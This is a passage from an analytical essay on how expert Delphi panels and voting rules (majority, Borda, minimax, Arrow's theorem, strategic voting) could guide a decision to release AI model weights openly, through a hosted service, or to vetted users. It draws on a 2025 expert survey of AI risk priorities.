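The largest relevant example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers AI risks in general. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The core team came from MIT FutureTech, a research group, and the University of Queensland. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis.

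The team recruited people through emails to a database of researchers and professionals, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public form for self-nominations. It could track responses for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. To qualify, an expert needed two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk or governance. About 79% were from Europe or North America, 68% were men, and nine said they worked for frontier AI companies. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) answered all three rounds.

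The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts chose the ones they knew about and rated only those, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In later rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, other members' anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved effort but also meant that someone in a hurry would leave an answer unchanged.

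Some experts changed their minds. After reading others' comments, one changed the education sector's rating from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems. Another, discussing false information, remained unconvinced that the public was extremely vulnerable because people already believe so many untrue things. Both gave reasons, which suggests they weren't merely conforming, although the team chose the published comments partly for their clarity.

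For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, to show how likely each level was within five years. The scale covered ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democracy. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 deaths, for example, or a loss of 1 million to 100 million dollars. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, at least 100 billion dollars in losses, or something as grave in another area, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this once for business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

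| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
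| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own behaviour. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. The five differ too little in severity to be ranked meaningfully. Under business as usual, the mean chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was above 10% for five and at least 5% for all 24.

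The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the panel's mean rather than how far apart the experts were, but the spread of their answers can be estimated from them. With about 100 experts, an interval as wide as the one for dangerous capabilities implies a standard deviation of around 25 percentage points. That is larger than the mean of 21.5%, so many experts must have answered well below the mean and some far above it.

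The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from the full list of 24. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a common set of facts) and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. If every expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one, so even the leading concern was only about twice as common as chance would predict.

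### Where this panel agreed and where it did not

Experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. They generally saw users and the public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as most responsible. Saeri and colleagues declared consensus when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it. (Their supplement gives 50% instead of 60%.) By this test, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

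Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes. Part of this contrast may be due to arithmetic. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the ratings must be 5, so the second condition is nearly met already. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half the ratings are 3. However, the first condition is harder to meet when the median is 5, because there are neighbouring ratings on only one side. The published percentages do not separate these two effects.

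The study applied no consensus test to severity because the usual thresholds are for single ratings, and each expert had given a spread of probabilities over five levels. Reducing each spread to one number would have hidden how unsure the expert was. This is a sensible reason not to use that test, but the published means can still hide two camps, as the median did in the example of nine ratings. A decision-maker would have learned more from a chart of how many experts put the probability of a catastrophe at less than 1%, 1–10%, 10–30% and more than 30%.

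In their view, the disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, and better evidence could in principle settle it, while the disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. More data would not settle whether the firms that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by other people's AI systems, because that depends on how one judges indirect causes. On severity, experts differed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misaligned AI and power centralization, which have no past record.

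The experts' comments suggest that the wording of the items also caused some disagreement. One objected that calling regulators responsible for AI-enabled fraud was like calling judges responsible for crime, because a regulator's job is to make others deal with the risk. Another thought that users would suffer from attacks on AI systems but were not "exposed" to them in the way developers are. These experts' ratings differ from the rest partly because they interpreted the items differently. A Delphi organiser can split or reword such items between rounds to reduce this disagreement.

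### What critics say about the probabilities

Some of the sharpest criticism came from panel members. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year losing their jobs for a year would count as a catastrophic loss, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Others thought that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks were already causing catastrophic losses, so their answers included a continuation of present losses. Most readers don't picture that when they hear of a 21% chance of catastrophe. The first member also asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which fell between the top two levels. The team had created this gap after a trial run by raising the catastrophic threshold, because some risks already exceeded the old one.

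The baseline is also unclear. When Slattery (2026) announced the results of *Prioritizing Risks from AI* on an online forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, Grilo suggested, AI might not have increased the risks and might merely be present wherever they arise. A panellist had similarly asked whether to count all the deaths resulting from biased medical tests or only those beyond what the most likely alternative would cause. The baseline matters a great deal for a release decision because the panel needs to know the marginal risk.

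Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that rating only their own field may add to that worry. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these cannot be compared directly with the survey's because they are for a far worse event, one that would kill some 800 million people.

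Later reports described the panel's figures less carefully. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) presented an average probability of about 21% as one in five scientists holding a view. The University of Queensland (2026) reported a probability of at least 10% for catastrophic outcomes from AI, as if the panel had estimated one overall figure, but the survey did not include that question. The probability of at least one catastrophe is at least as high as that of the most likely kind, so the panel's averages imply an overall figure of more than 20%. Adding up the 24 risks would not give the total, because they overlap.

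MIT Sloan described the risks as far above standard tolerability thresholds, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years "intolerable". The paper makes a similar argument, citing American guidelines for dams. But it also describes 10% as only a reference level for comparing risks, and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below that level.

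### What the study leaves open about releases

The survey covered what could go wrong and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work, what they would cost or whether developers should publish weights. Its results cannot settle whether to publish, because the two harms that most divide people over open weights both rank near the top. Someone who favours VETTED can cite the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and someone who favours OPEN can cite the 18% for power centralization. Both figures stay above 10% with mitigations.

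The categories are also too broad for this purpose. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both states building autonomous weapons and lone criminals using a downloaded model, and publishing weights would affect the two very differently. Timing is another problem, because the last round ended in November 2025 and the cyber abilities of the best closed models had jumped by the time the results appeared in June 2026.

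Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and practical different measures would be. Researchers in another field have already run a similar study. For *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, which concerns unreliable laboratory materials, a panel rated each proposed action twice from 1 to 9, once for effectiveness and once for whether people could realistically adopt it by 2030. Panellists could answer "don't know", and the organisers used the spread test to find disagreement. AI experts could rate OPEN, HOSTED and VETTED in the same way. They might agree that VETTED would reduce misuse but disagree about whether a developer could screen thousands of applicants fairly. A single rating of VETTED would mix these two judgments.

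### The policy Delphi

Murray Turoff, a specialist in computer-assisted group communication, went further and gave up consensus as the goal. In a chapter of *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975), a collection edited with Harold Linstone, Turoff describes a policy Delphi, whose organisers look for the strongest opposing views on a policy and the best evidence for each. Turoff argues that a policy question has informed advocates but no experts who can supply the answer, so it is more useful to show a decision-maker all the options and the arguments about them than to have a group make the decision.

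The participants first help to define the issue and list the options, so that the organisers do not determine the result by leaving an option out. They then state their initial positions, and the organisers look for the reasons behind any disagreement. In later rounds, the participants judge those reasons and reconsider the options. They rate items for desirability, feasibility, importance and confidence, usually on four-point scales so that they cannot choose a neutral midpoint, such as 5 on a nine-point scale.

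A policy Delphi on the release of a model like GLM-5.3 might include items such as these:

| Rating | Item | What a split would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Another developer will publish an equally capable model within six months. | Different forecasts, which events will test |
| Feasibility | A developer could approve a small hospital for VETTED within a week. | Different views of a practical matter, which a trial could settle |
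| Importance | No small group of companies should control access to the best models. | Different values |
| Desirability | The developer should publish the weights now. | Opposed positions, whose reasons the other items help to explain |

The organisers would then put each side's best argument to the other. They could ask members of the misuse group whether they would still oppose OPEN if they were sure an equivalent open model would appear next month. Members who would drop their opposition are relying on a forecast about rivals. The others have some other reason, perhaps that a developer should not contribute to harm even when others will, and no forecast will change their minds. The organisers could also ask members of the equal-access group whether they would accept HOSTED if the law guaranteed everyone access on equal terms. Those who would accept it are worried about being shut out,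 and the others object to the developer's control itself.

This gives the organisers a lot of power, because they decide which arguments count as the strongest and how to word them. They can limit it by letting each side approve the statement of its own case before the other side reads it. A search for opposing views can make a position held by three people look as substantial as one held by 60, so the report should give the number of members who hold each. A developer that asked 100 experts to rank OPEN, HOSTED and VETTED would understand much better why they disagree, but would still need a rule for turning their rankings into a choice.

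## Can a majority of experts choose between release options?

When a panel has two options, a majority vote settles the matter unless it ends in a tie. With three, every option can lose to another one, even though each expert has a clear and consistent ranking. The example panel of 100 experts is in this position. Its groups rank the options as follows:

| Group | Members | First | Second | Third |
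|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | VETTED | HOSTED | OPEN |
| Equal access | 35 | HOSTED | OPEN | VETTED |
| Cyber defence | 25 | OPEN | VETTED | HOSTED |

The misuse group wants to keep the model away from attackers. Screening keeps most of them out, and a monitored service at least lets the developer close their accounts, but nobody can screen users or close accounts once the weights are public.

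The equal-access group ranks the options by who could use the model in practice. It puts HOSTED first because a rural clinic could use the model through a web browser on the first day. OPEN is second because its rules exclude nobody, but few clinics own computers that can run a model of this size. VETTED is last because the developer decides who gets access.

The cyber-defence group is thinking of cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. OPEN lets defenders analyse an attack without asking anyone, while VETTED makes them wait for approval. The group ranks HOSTED last because its filters block defenders' requests as well as attackers'.

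### A majority against every option

If the panel votes on two options at a time and everyone votes according to their ranking, these are the results:

| Vote | Winner's supporters | Loser's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| VETTED beats HOSTED | 65 (misuse, cyber defence) | 35 (equal access) |
| HOSTED beats OPEN | 75 (misuse, equal access) | 25 (cyber defence) |
| OPEN beats VETTED | 60 (equal access, cyber defence) | 40 (misuse) |

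Majorities of the panel prefer VETTED to HOSTED, HOSTED to OPEN, and OPEN to VETTED. This is a *majority cycle*, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The panel therefore has no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in pairwise votes.

The cycle arises because a different set of members forms the majority in each comparison, even though every member's own ranking is consistent. For example, the cyber-defence group joins one group to help VETTED beat HOSTED, and the other to help OPEN beat VETTED. The cycle remains as long as the three groups hold these rankings and each has less than half the members, because any two groups can then outvote the third.

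Whichever option the panel recommends, at least 60 members prefer one particular alternative to it. A critic could truthfully say that most of the experts preferred that alternative.

### How the voting rule settles the result

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, VETTED wins with 40 votes to 35 for HOSTED and 25 for OPEN. The *Borda count* gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for a last place:

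- HOSTED: 40 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 0 = 110
- VETTED: 40 × 2 + 35 × 0 + 25 × 1 = 105
- OPEN: 40 × 0 + 35 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 85

HOSTED wins the Borda count, although 65 of the 100 members prefer VETTED to it. Those 65 each rank VETTED one place above HOSTED, which gives VETTED 65 more points than HOSTED. The other 35 each rank HOSTED two places above VETTED, which gives HOSTED 70 more points than VETTED. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, attribute such differences between the rules to the strength of people's preferences, which the Borda count partly takes into account.

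However, the Borda count is a crude measure of how strongly members prefer one option to another. The 35 members put HOSTED two places above VETTED only because OPEN is on the list and they rank it in between. If the developer ruled out OPEN before the vote, VETTED would beat HOSTED by 65 points to 35. Including OPEN therefore changes the winner, even though OPEN finishes last. A small change in the panel would also change the winner. If the misuse group had two more members and the equal-access group two fewer, VETTED would win the Borda count by 109 points to 108.

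The panel could instead hold two votes in succession, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. Then the order of the votes decides everything:

| First vote | Second vote | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| VETTED beats HOSTED | OPEN beats VETTED | OPEN |
| HOSTED beats OPEN | VETTED beats HOSTED | VETTED |
| OPEN beats VETTED | HOSTED beats OPEN | HOSTED |

The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any result by choosing the order, and each order sounds reasonable. It seems natural to settle first whether to publish the weights at all, which leads to VETTED. It seems just as natural to work out the best form of restricted access first and then compare it with publication, which leads to OPEN.

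Mathematicians have designed rules specifically for cycles, but these disagree too. One of them, minimax, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. VETTED loses to OPEN by 20 votes, HOSTED loses to VETTED by 30, and OPEN loses to HOSTED by 50, so VETTED wins. A good argument for this choice is that VETTED is the closest to being a Condorcet winner. It would beat both rivals if 11 of the 60 members who prefer OPEN to VETTED reversed that preference. HOSTED would need 16 such reversals and OPEN would need 26.

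*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) adapts PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to votes. In a three-way cycle, the method favours the option whose victory is largest relative to its defeat. HOSTED wins by 50 votes and loses by 30, a ratio of 1.67, while VETTED wins by 30 and loses by 20, a ratio of 1.5. The method would therefore choose HOSTED, though by a tiny margin. Todd and Volić tested it on 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner, and it picked the same winner as minimax and two other established rules in only six.

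Repeated votes over time can have the same effect as a chair. Suppose the developer starts with HOSTED and consults the panel every year, and each time somebody proposes the option that a majority prefers to the current one. In the first year the panel replaces HOSTED with VETTED by 65 votes to 35. In the second it replaces VETTED with OPEN by 60 to 40. In the third year 75 members want to go back to HOSTED, the largest majority of the three, but they can't because copies of the weights have already spread widely.

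One defence of majority cycles is weaker when the vote is on publishing weights, because the losing group cannot reverse publication later. Barbaro and Kurella note that some theorists regard cycles as a protection for minorities, since a group that loses today can hope to join a different majority tomorrow.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, asked whether any rule could avoid these problems. Condorcet and others had studied particular rules one by one. Arrow began with conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules met them. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five:

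- The rule works for any combination of rankings that the members might hold.
- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every member prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- No single member's preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each member ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts C.

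Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails the second condition. The Borda count fails the fifth, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the effect of OPEN on the other two options showed.

The panel's rankings help to explain why. Suppose that under some rule, the misuse and equal-access groups prevail whenever they agree. Both prefer HOSTED to OPEN, so the collective ranking puts HOSTED above OPEN. Wherever it puts VETTED, one group prevails against everyone else. If it puts VETTED above OPEN, the misuse group does, because only that group prefers VETTED to OPEN. If it doesn't, VETTED must be below HOSTED, and the equal-access group prevails, because only that group prefers HOSTED to VETTED.

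That group's power must extend beyond one pair of options. Suppose it is the misuse group, which prevailed in ranking VETTED above OPEN. By the fifth condition, it will prevail again whenever the members compare those two options in the same way, wherever they rank HOSTED. If the misuse group ranks VETTED first, OPEN second and HOSTED third, and everyone else ranks OPEN first, the combined ranking must put VETTED above OPEN because the group prevails on that pair, and OPEN above HOSTED because everybody agrees. To avoid a cycle, it must then put VETTED above HOSTED, even if every other member prefers HOSTED to VETTED. Similar steps extend the group's power to every pair.

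The same argument applies to any group that prevails whenever its members agree. No matter how we split the group in two, one part can prevail alone. By the third condition, the whole panel is such a group. We can therefore start with all 100 members and keep splitting the part that prevails until we reach a single person whose preferences always prevail, which the fourth condition forbids.

The theorem concerns rules that people choose before they know the rankings. It still matters to a developer that has already seen the panel's rankings and needs only one answer. Anyone who picks the rule at that stage is picking the winner, because they know that plurality will select VETTED and the Borda count will select HOSTED.

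Critics have questioned the fifth condition most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that it excludes information most people would consider relevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, for instance, it forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot, to judge whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. A panel that agrees with Mackie can defend the Borda count, but it must then accept that adding or removing a losing option may change its advice.

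Another response is to collect more than rankings. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. If members could grade the options on a scale that meant the same thing to all of them, the theorem would not apply. The example panel would find it hard to agree on such a scale, for the same reason it could not average misuse and concentrated power.

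### Why several dimensions make cycles worse

Barbaro and Kurella summarise results that go beyond Arrow's theorem by showing how far a cycle can extend. These results assume that policies differ along several dimensions and that people prefer policies close to their own ideal. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a Condorcet winner then requires an unusual symmetry, in which people's ideals balance each other on opposite sides of the winning policy. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without this symmetry, a cycle can extend across the entire set of options, so whoever controls the sequence of votes can in principle lead a majority from any policy to any other.

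The example panel fits this description. Suppose policies differ in breadth, from 0 (a handful of users) to 11 (everyone), and in users' freedom from the developer's control, from 0 (none) to 8 (complete). OPEN is then at (11, 8), with breadth given first. HOSTED might be at (10, 0) and VETTED at (1, 2). Let the misuse group's ideal be (5, 1), the equal-access group's (11, 1) and the cyber-defence group's (5, 7). If each group prefers options closer to its ideal, these positions produce the three rankings in the first table.

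The panel now also considers intermediate policies, starting with a compromise at (7, 3). The chair proposes three changes in turn. The table gives each policy's distance from each group's ideal, so a smaller number is better for that group.

| Policy | Misuse | Equal access | Cyber defence | Vote to replace the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | – |
| (7, 0) | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 75 to 25 |
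| (11, 5) | 7.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 60 to 40 |
| (0, 5) | 6.4 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 65 to 35 |

Each change wins a clear majority, but the panel ends up giving the model to a few users, which all three groups consider worse than the policy they started with.

A real chair would find this hard to do, because the chair must know every member's ideal policy, and members must judge each proposal without considering which votes will follow. A panel that can choose only between OPEN, HOSTED and VETTED also cannot end up with any other policy. But somebody has to draw up that list, and delays, licence terms and exemptions for particular users would all give that person more policies to choose from.

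A panel whose members worried only about misuse would be much less likely to produce a cycle. They might disagree about how much misuse to tolerate in return for wider use, but they could all rank the options by risk in the same order, from OPEN as the riskiest to VETTED as the least risky. When people disagree about which risks matter, a single order may not fit everyone's preferences. HOSTED falls between the other two options on misuse risk, but the cyber-defence group considers it the worst of the three.

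### When one shared order is enough

In 1948, the Scottish economist Duncan Black found a condition under which majority voting works well. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be put in one left-to-right order such that each member likes options less the further they lie to either side of their favourite. Members can still have different favourites. Black proved that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, pairwise majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites in that order.

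The median voter's favourite beats any option to its right because the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further left form a majority that prefers it. Those further left prefer it because it is closer to their own favourites. The same reasoning applies to options on the left. With an even number of voters, such as 100, ties can still upset the ranking, but a casting vote can fix this if it also fits the shared order.

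The obvious order for the example panel's options is OPEN, HOSTED, VETTED, from least to most restricted. The misuse group's ranking fits this order because the group prefers VETTED to HOSTED and HOSTED to OPEN. The equal-access group's ranking also fits, with its peak at HOSTED in the middle. Only the cyber-defence group's ranking doesn't fit. That group likes OPEN best, VETTED second and HOSTED least, so its preference falls from OPEN to HOSTED and then rises at VETTED.

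List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measure how close a group is to Black's condition by the largest share of members whose rankings fit a single order. For this panel the share is 75%, but the minimum possible with three options and no ties in anyone's ranking is two-thirds. A ranking of three options fails to fit an order only if it puts the order's middle option last. At least one of the three options must be ranked last by no more than a third of the members, so putting that option in the middle gives an order that fits at least two-thirds of them.

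The panel would not need to reach 100% to escape the cycle. If 16 of the 25 cyber-defence members moved HOSTED above VETTED, HOSTED would beat VETTED by 51 votes to 49 and become the Condorcet winner. They might well make this change if the developer found a quick way to exempt defenders from the filters. Structured discussion might also bring rankings closer to a shared order, which List and colleagues tested.

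The cycle can also disappear without any change in the cyber-defence group's rankings. People who support equal access because they distrust the developer's control, as many real advocates do, would rank OPEN above HOSTED. If 26 of the 35 equal-access members did this, OPEN would beat HOSTED by 51 to 49, and it already beats VETTED. Black's condition is therefore sufficient for a majority winner but not necessary. Which option wins depends on which members change their rankings.

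### How often cycles occur

William Riker, an American political scientist, argued in 1982 that such results undermine majority rule itself. If the outcome depends on the voting rule and the order of votes, it is hard to describe as what the people want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Riker's followers consider the idea of government by the will of the people an incoherent illusion. Mackie and others reply that cycles are rare in practice, so we can learn little about most actual votes from a theory of what could happen.

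Theorists had expected cycles to be common because they often assumed that every possible ranking was equally likely. Under that assumption, a cycle occurs about 9% of the time with three options and a large group, and nearly half the time with ten options and 25 voters.

Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, in *Behavioural social choice*, call these calculations mathematically correct but misleading. If all rankings are equally likely, the options are tied in the population, so chance alone decides which option wins in any group of voters. Real populations nearly always lean one way, and a large group of voters will usually reproduce that lean. Regenwetter and colleagues found virtually no evidence of cycles in ballots and surveys.

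Newer and larger collections of data mostly support them. Todd and Volić looked for Condorcet winners in four sets of ranked votes:

| Votes | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 national elections in 59 countries, using surveys in which people rated parties or candidates. They found only one majority cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

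Their explanation is close to Black's theorem. Most voters like parties less the further those parties are from them politically, so few people rank the party in the middle last. In a sample of 938 people from the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 votes, and the VVD beat the Green party by only 8. A cycle was less likely than these small margins might suggest, because only about 50 people held the ranking that would most easily have produced one, with the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last. On the example panel, 25 of the 100 members hold the corresponding ranking.

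Cycles do happen, though. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the seat under the instant-runoff rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers their votes. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) points out that Manigo would have won if Resnick had not run.

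Cycles are also more common outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of its varied data sets of real-world rankings, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities.

### From electorates to expert panels

Elections are only a rough guide to expert panels, which usually have far fewer members and so are more affected by chance. The online polls in Todd and Volić's data are closer in size. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 voters on average, but more than a quarter of all the polls had no such winner. This is partly because small groups often produce ties and partly because the lists of options were long, with an average of nine in the polls that had a winner. In an earlier set of 10,354 polls from the same website, cycles appeared in 17% of those with at least ten votes but in only 2.1% of those with at least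 100. Chance should therefore pose little problem for a panel of 100 experts choosing among three options.

The structure of opinion is a bigger worry, because a larger panel doesn't help. The example panel would have the same cycle with 100,000 members in the same proportions. Experts on open weights have no scale as familiar as left and right, which voters in national elections have learned from years of party politics. An organiser who deliberately recruits specialists in misuse, access and cyber defence may also be bringing together the blocs that produce a cycle.

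Disagreement along several dimensions does not guarantee a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying dimensions to describe voters' ratings in 49% of their elections and two in another 34%, yet they found almost no cycles. In the example panel, the equal-access group and the misuse group care about quite different things, but both groups' rankings fit the same ordering of the options. The panel's cycle comes from a third group, which is large enough to affect the result and whose members all rank the middle option last.

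Votes within a profession are perhaps the nearest evidence. Todd and Volić's US data include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, all of which had a Condorcet winner. The only two elections in the data without one were in Oakland and for a city council seat in Minneapolis. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* compared pairwise majorities, the Borda count and plurality in four of the association's elections and found that they largely agreed. But psychologists choosing a president vote in large numbers and judge candidates for one job, whereas experts deciding whether to release model weights must weigh risks as different as cyberattacks and monopoly.

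So Riker's general conclusion looks too strong for electorates, and a panel with three options should not assume it has a cycle. It should not assume it has a majority winner either, especially if each option is the last choice of a sizeable group. On the example panel, 40 members rank OPEN last, 35 VETTED and 25 HOSTED. An organiser who has collected full rankings can find out whether there is a majority winner by counting three pairwise votes. One who has asked only for first choices would see VETTED ahead and would not learn that 60 members prefer OPEN to it.

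## Can experts steer the result by misreporting their views?

If everyone ranks the options honestly, HOSTED wins the example panel's Borda count with 110 points, ahead of VETTED with 105 and OPEN with 85. The misuse group ranks VETTED first, HOSTED second and OPEN last. If ten of its 40 members rank HOSTED last instead, HOSTED falls to 100 points and VETTED wins, although nobody has changed their mind. These ten members are *voting strategically*, which means misreporting their views to get a collective result they prefer.

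When at least three options can win, a member can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else is honest. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, that this is true of every rule that picks a single winner from the members' rankings, provided that members may hold any ranking and no one member always gets their favourite. With only two options, majority voting avoids this problem, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

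Plurality voting, for example, only shifts the chance to gain by misreporting to another group. If everyone votes honestly, VETTED wins with 40 votes. The equal-access group ranks VETTED last, and if 16 of its 35 members vote for OPEN, their second choice, instead of HOSTED, OPEN wins by 41 votes to 40.

The theorem does not establish how often such situations arise. It also concerns a single voter, and no single member of the example panel can change the Borda result. HOSTED leads by five points, and one false ranking reduces that lead by only one. On a panel of 101 with 41 misuse, 34 equal-access and 26 cyber-defence members, HOSTED would lead by one point. One false ranking would then produce a tie, and VETTED would win if the panel's tie-breaking rule favoured it.

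### When a false ranking backfires

Each misuse expert who falsely ranks HOSTED last moves a point from HOSTED to OPEN, the option that expert least wants.

| Misuse experts ranking HOSTED last | VETTED | HOSTED | OPEN | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 110 | 85 | HOSTED |
| 6 | 105 | 104 | 91 | VETTED |
| 19 | 105 | 91 | 104 | VETTED |
| 21 | 105 | 89 | 106 | OPEN |
| 40 | 105 | 70 | 125 | OPEN |

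The trick works if 6 to 19 members try it. (Five produce a tie with HOSTED, and 20 produce a tie with OPEN.) If all 40 try it, they get their worst outcome. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, call this "strategic overshooting". They give an example with four voters in which one false Borda ballot helps two like-minded voters, but a second elects the option they both like least.

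The cyber-defence group can misreport without this danger. HOSTED is its last choice, so misreporting can't give it a worse result. If at least six of its 25 members move VETTED above OPEN, VETTED wins. Slinko and White proved that under every rule covered by the theorem, there is some situation in which a voter can misreport safely in this sense, as long as voters with other preferences stay honest.

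Other experts may misreport in response. Suppose ten misuse experts rank HOSTED last, which puts VETTED ahead, and the equal-access group finds out. If 11 of its members then rank OPEN above HOSTED, OPEN wins by 106 points to 105. The equal-access group gets its second choice instead of its third, and the misuse group ends up worse off than if it had been honest.

### How much a strategist needs to know

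Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, studied how often a voter gains by submitting a false ranking. They assumed that every ranking was equally likely and had a randomly chosen voter submit a random one. If a rule treats the options alike and is far from a dictatorship, the voter's chance of gaining falls no faster than one over the number of voters. This rules out a voting method that is almost never open to manipulation, but the chance can still be small. Under plurality voting, the share of situations that any single voter can exploit falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters.

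Groups of experts who misreport together pose a greater risk than individuals. Slinko and White cite work showing that when voters' rankings are independent, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters (10 for 100 voters) almost never has an opportunity to manipulate the result, and a much larger one almost always does. These results describe very large electorates, so they are only a rough guide to a panel, and experts who share an employer or a cause are not independent. Still, the results suggest that the organiser of a 100-member panel should worry more about a bloc of 20 than about a single member.

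To misreport safely, an expert also needs information about the other ballots. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, looked for false ballots that could never leave a voter worse off than an honest ballot and would sometimes leave them better off. Under the Borda count, a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no such option. For example, a misuse expert who ranks HOSTED last might cause OPEN to win. Most rules also give voters no such option if they learn only which option is currently winning. But under most rules that award points by rank, voters who know the current scores can find such ballots.

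This is awkward for a Delphi study, which depends on telling members how the group answered. If the organiser announces after the first round that the scores are 110, 105 and 85, the misuse group can work out that it needs at least six false rankings. The organiser could circulate the arguments and withhold the totals until the last round, but members would then lose some of the feedback that makes Delphi useful, because they couldn't see how unusual their own views were. Making the calculation difficult wouldn't work here, because three options have only six possible rankings and a member can try them all.

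Members of an anonymous panel can also exaggerate without risking embarrassment, and several can agree on their answers beforehand without the others noticing. Delphi organisers usually ask people with extreme estimates to explain them, which rewards exaggeration by putting their arguments in front of everyone. But anonymity lets an employee of an AI company give an answer that the company would dislike. The organiser can keep part of this protection by recording who said what and hiding it only from the other members.

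### Exaggerated estimates

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that publishing a model will lead to a major cyberattack within a year, and their honest answers are 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 30%. The mean is 12% and the median is 5%. If the expert who believes 30% reports 80%, the mean rises to 22% but the median stays at 5%.

Averaging low probabilities favours experts who exaggerate upwards, because a low estimate can rise further than it can fall. If the three experts with the lowest estimates all answered 0%, the mean would fall only from 12% to 10%, whereas the two with the highest estimates could raise it to 42% by answering 100%.

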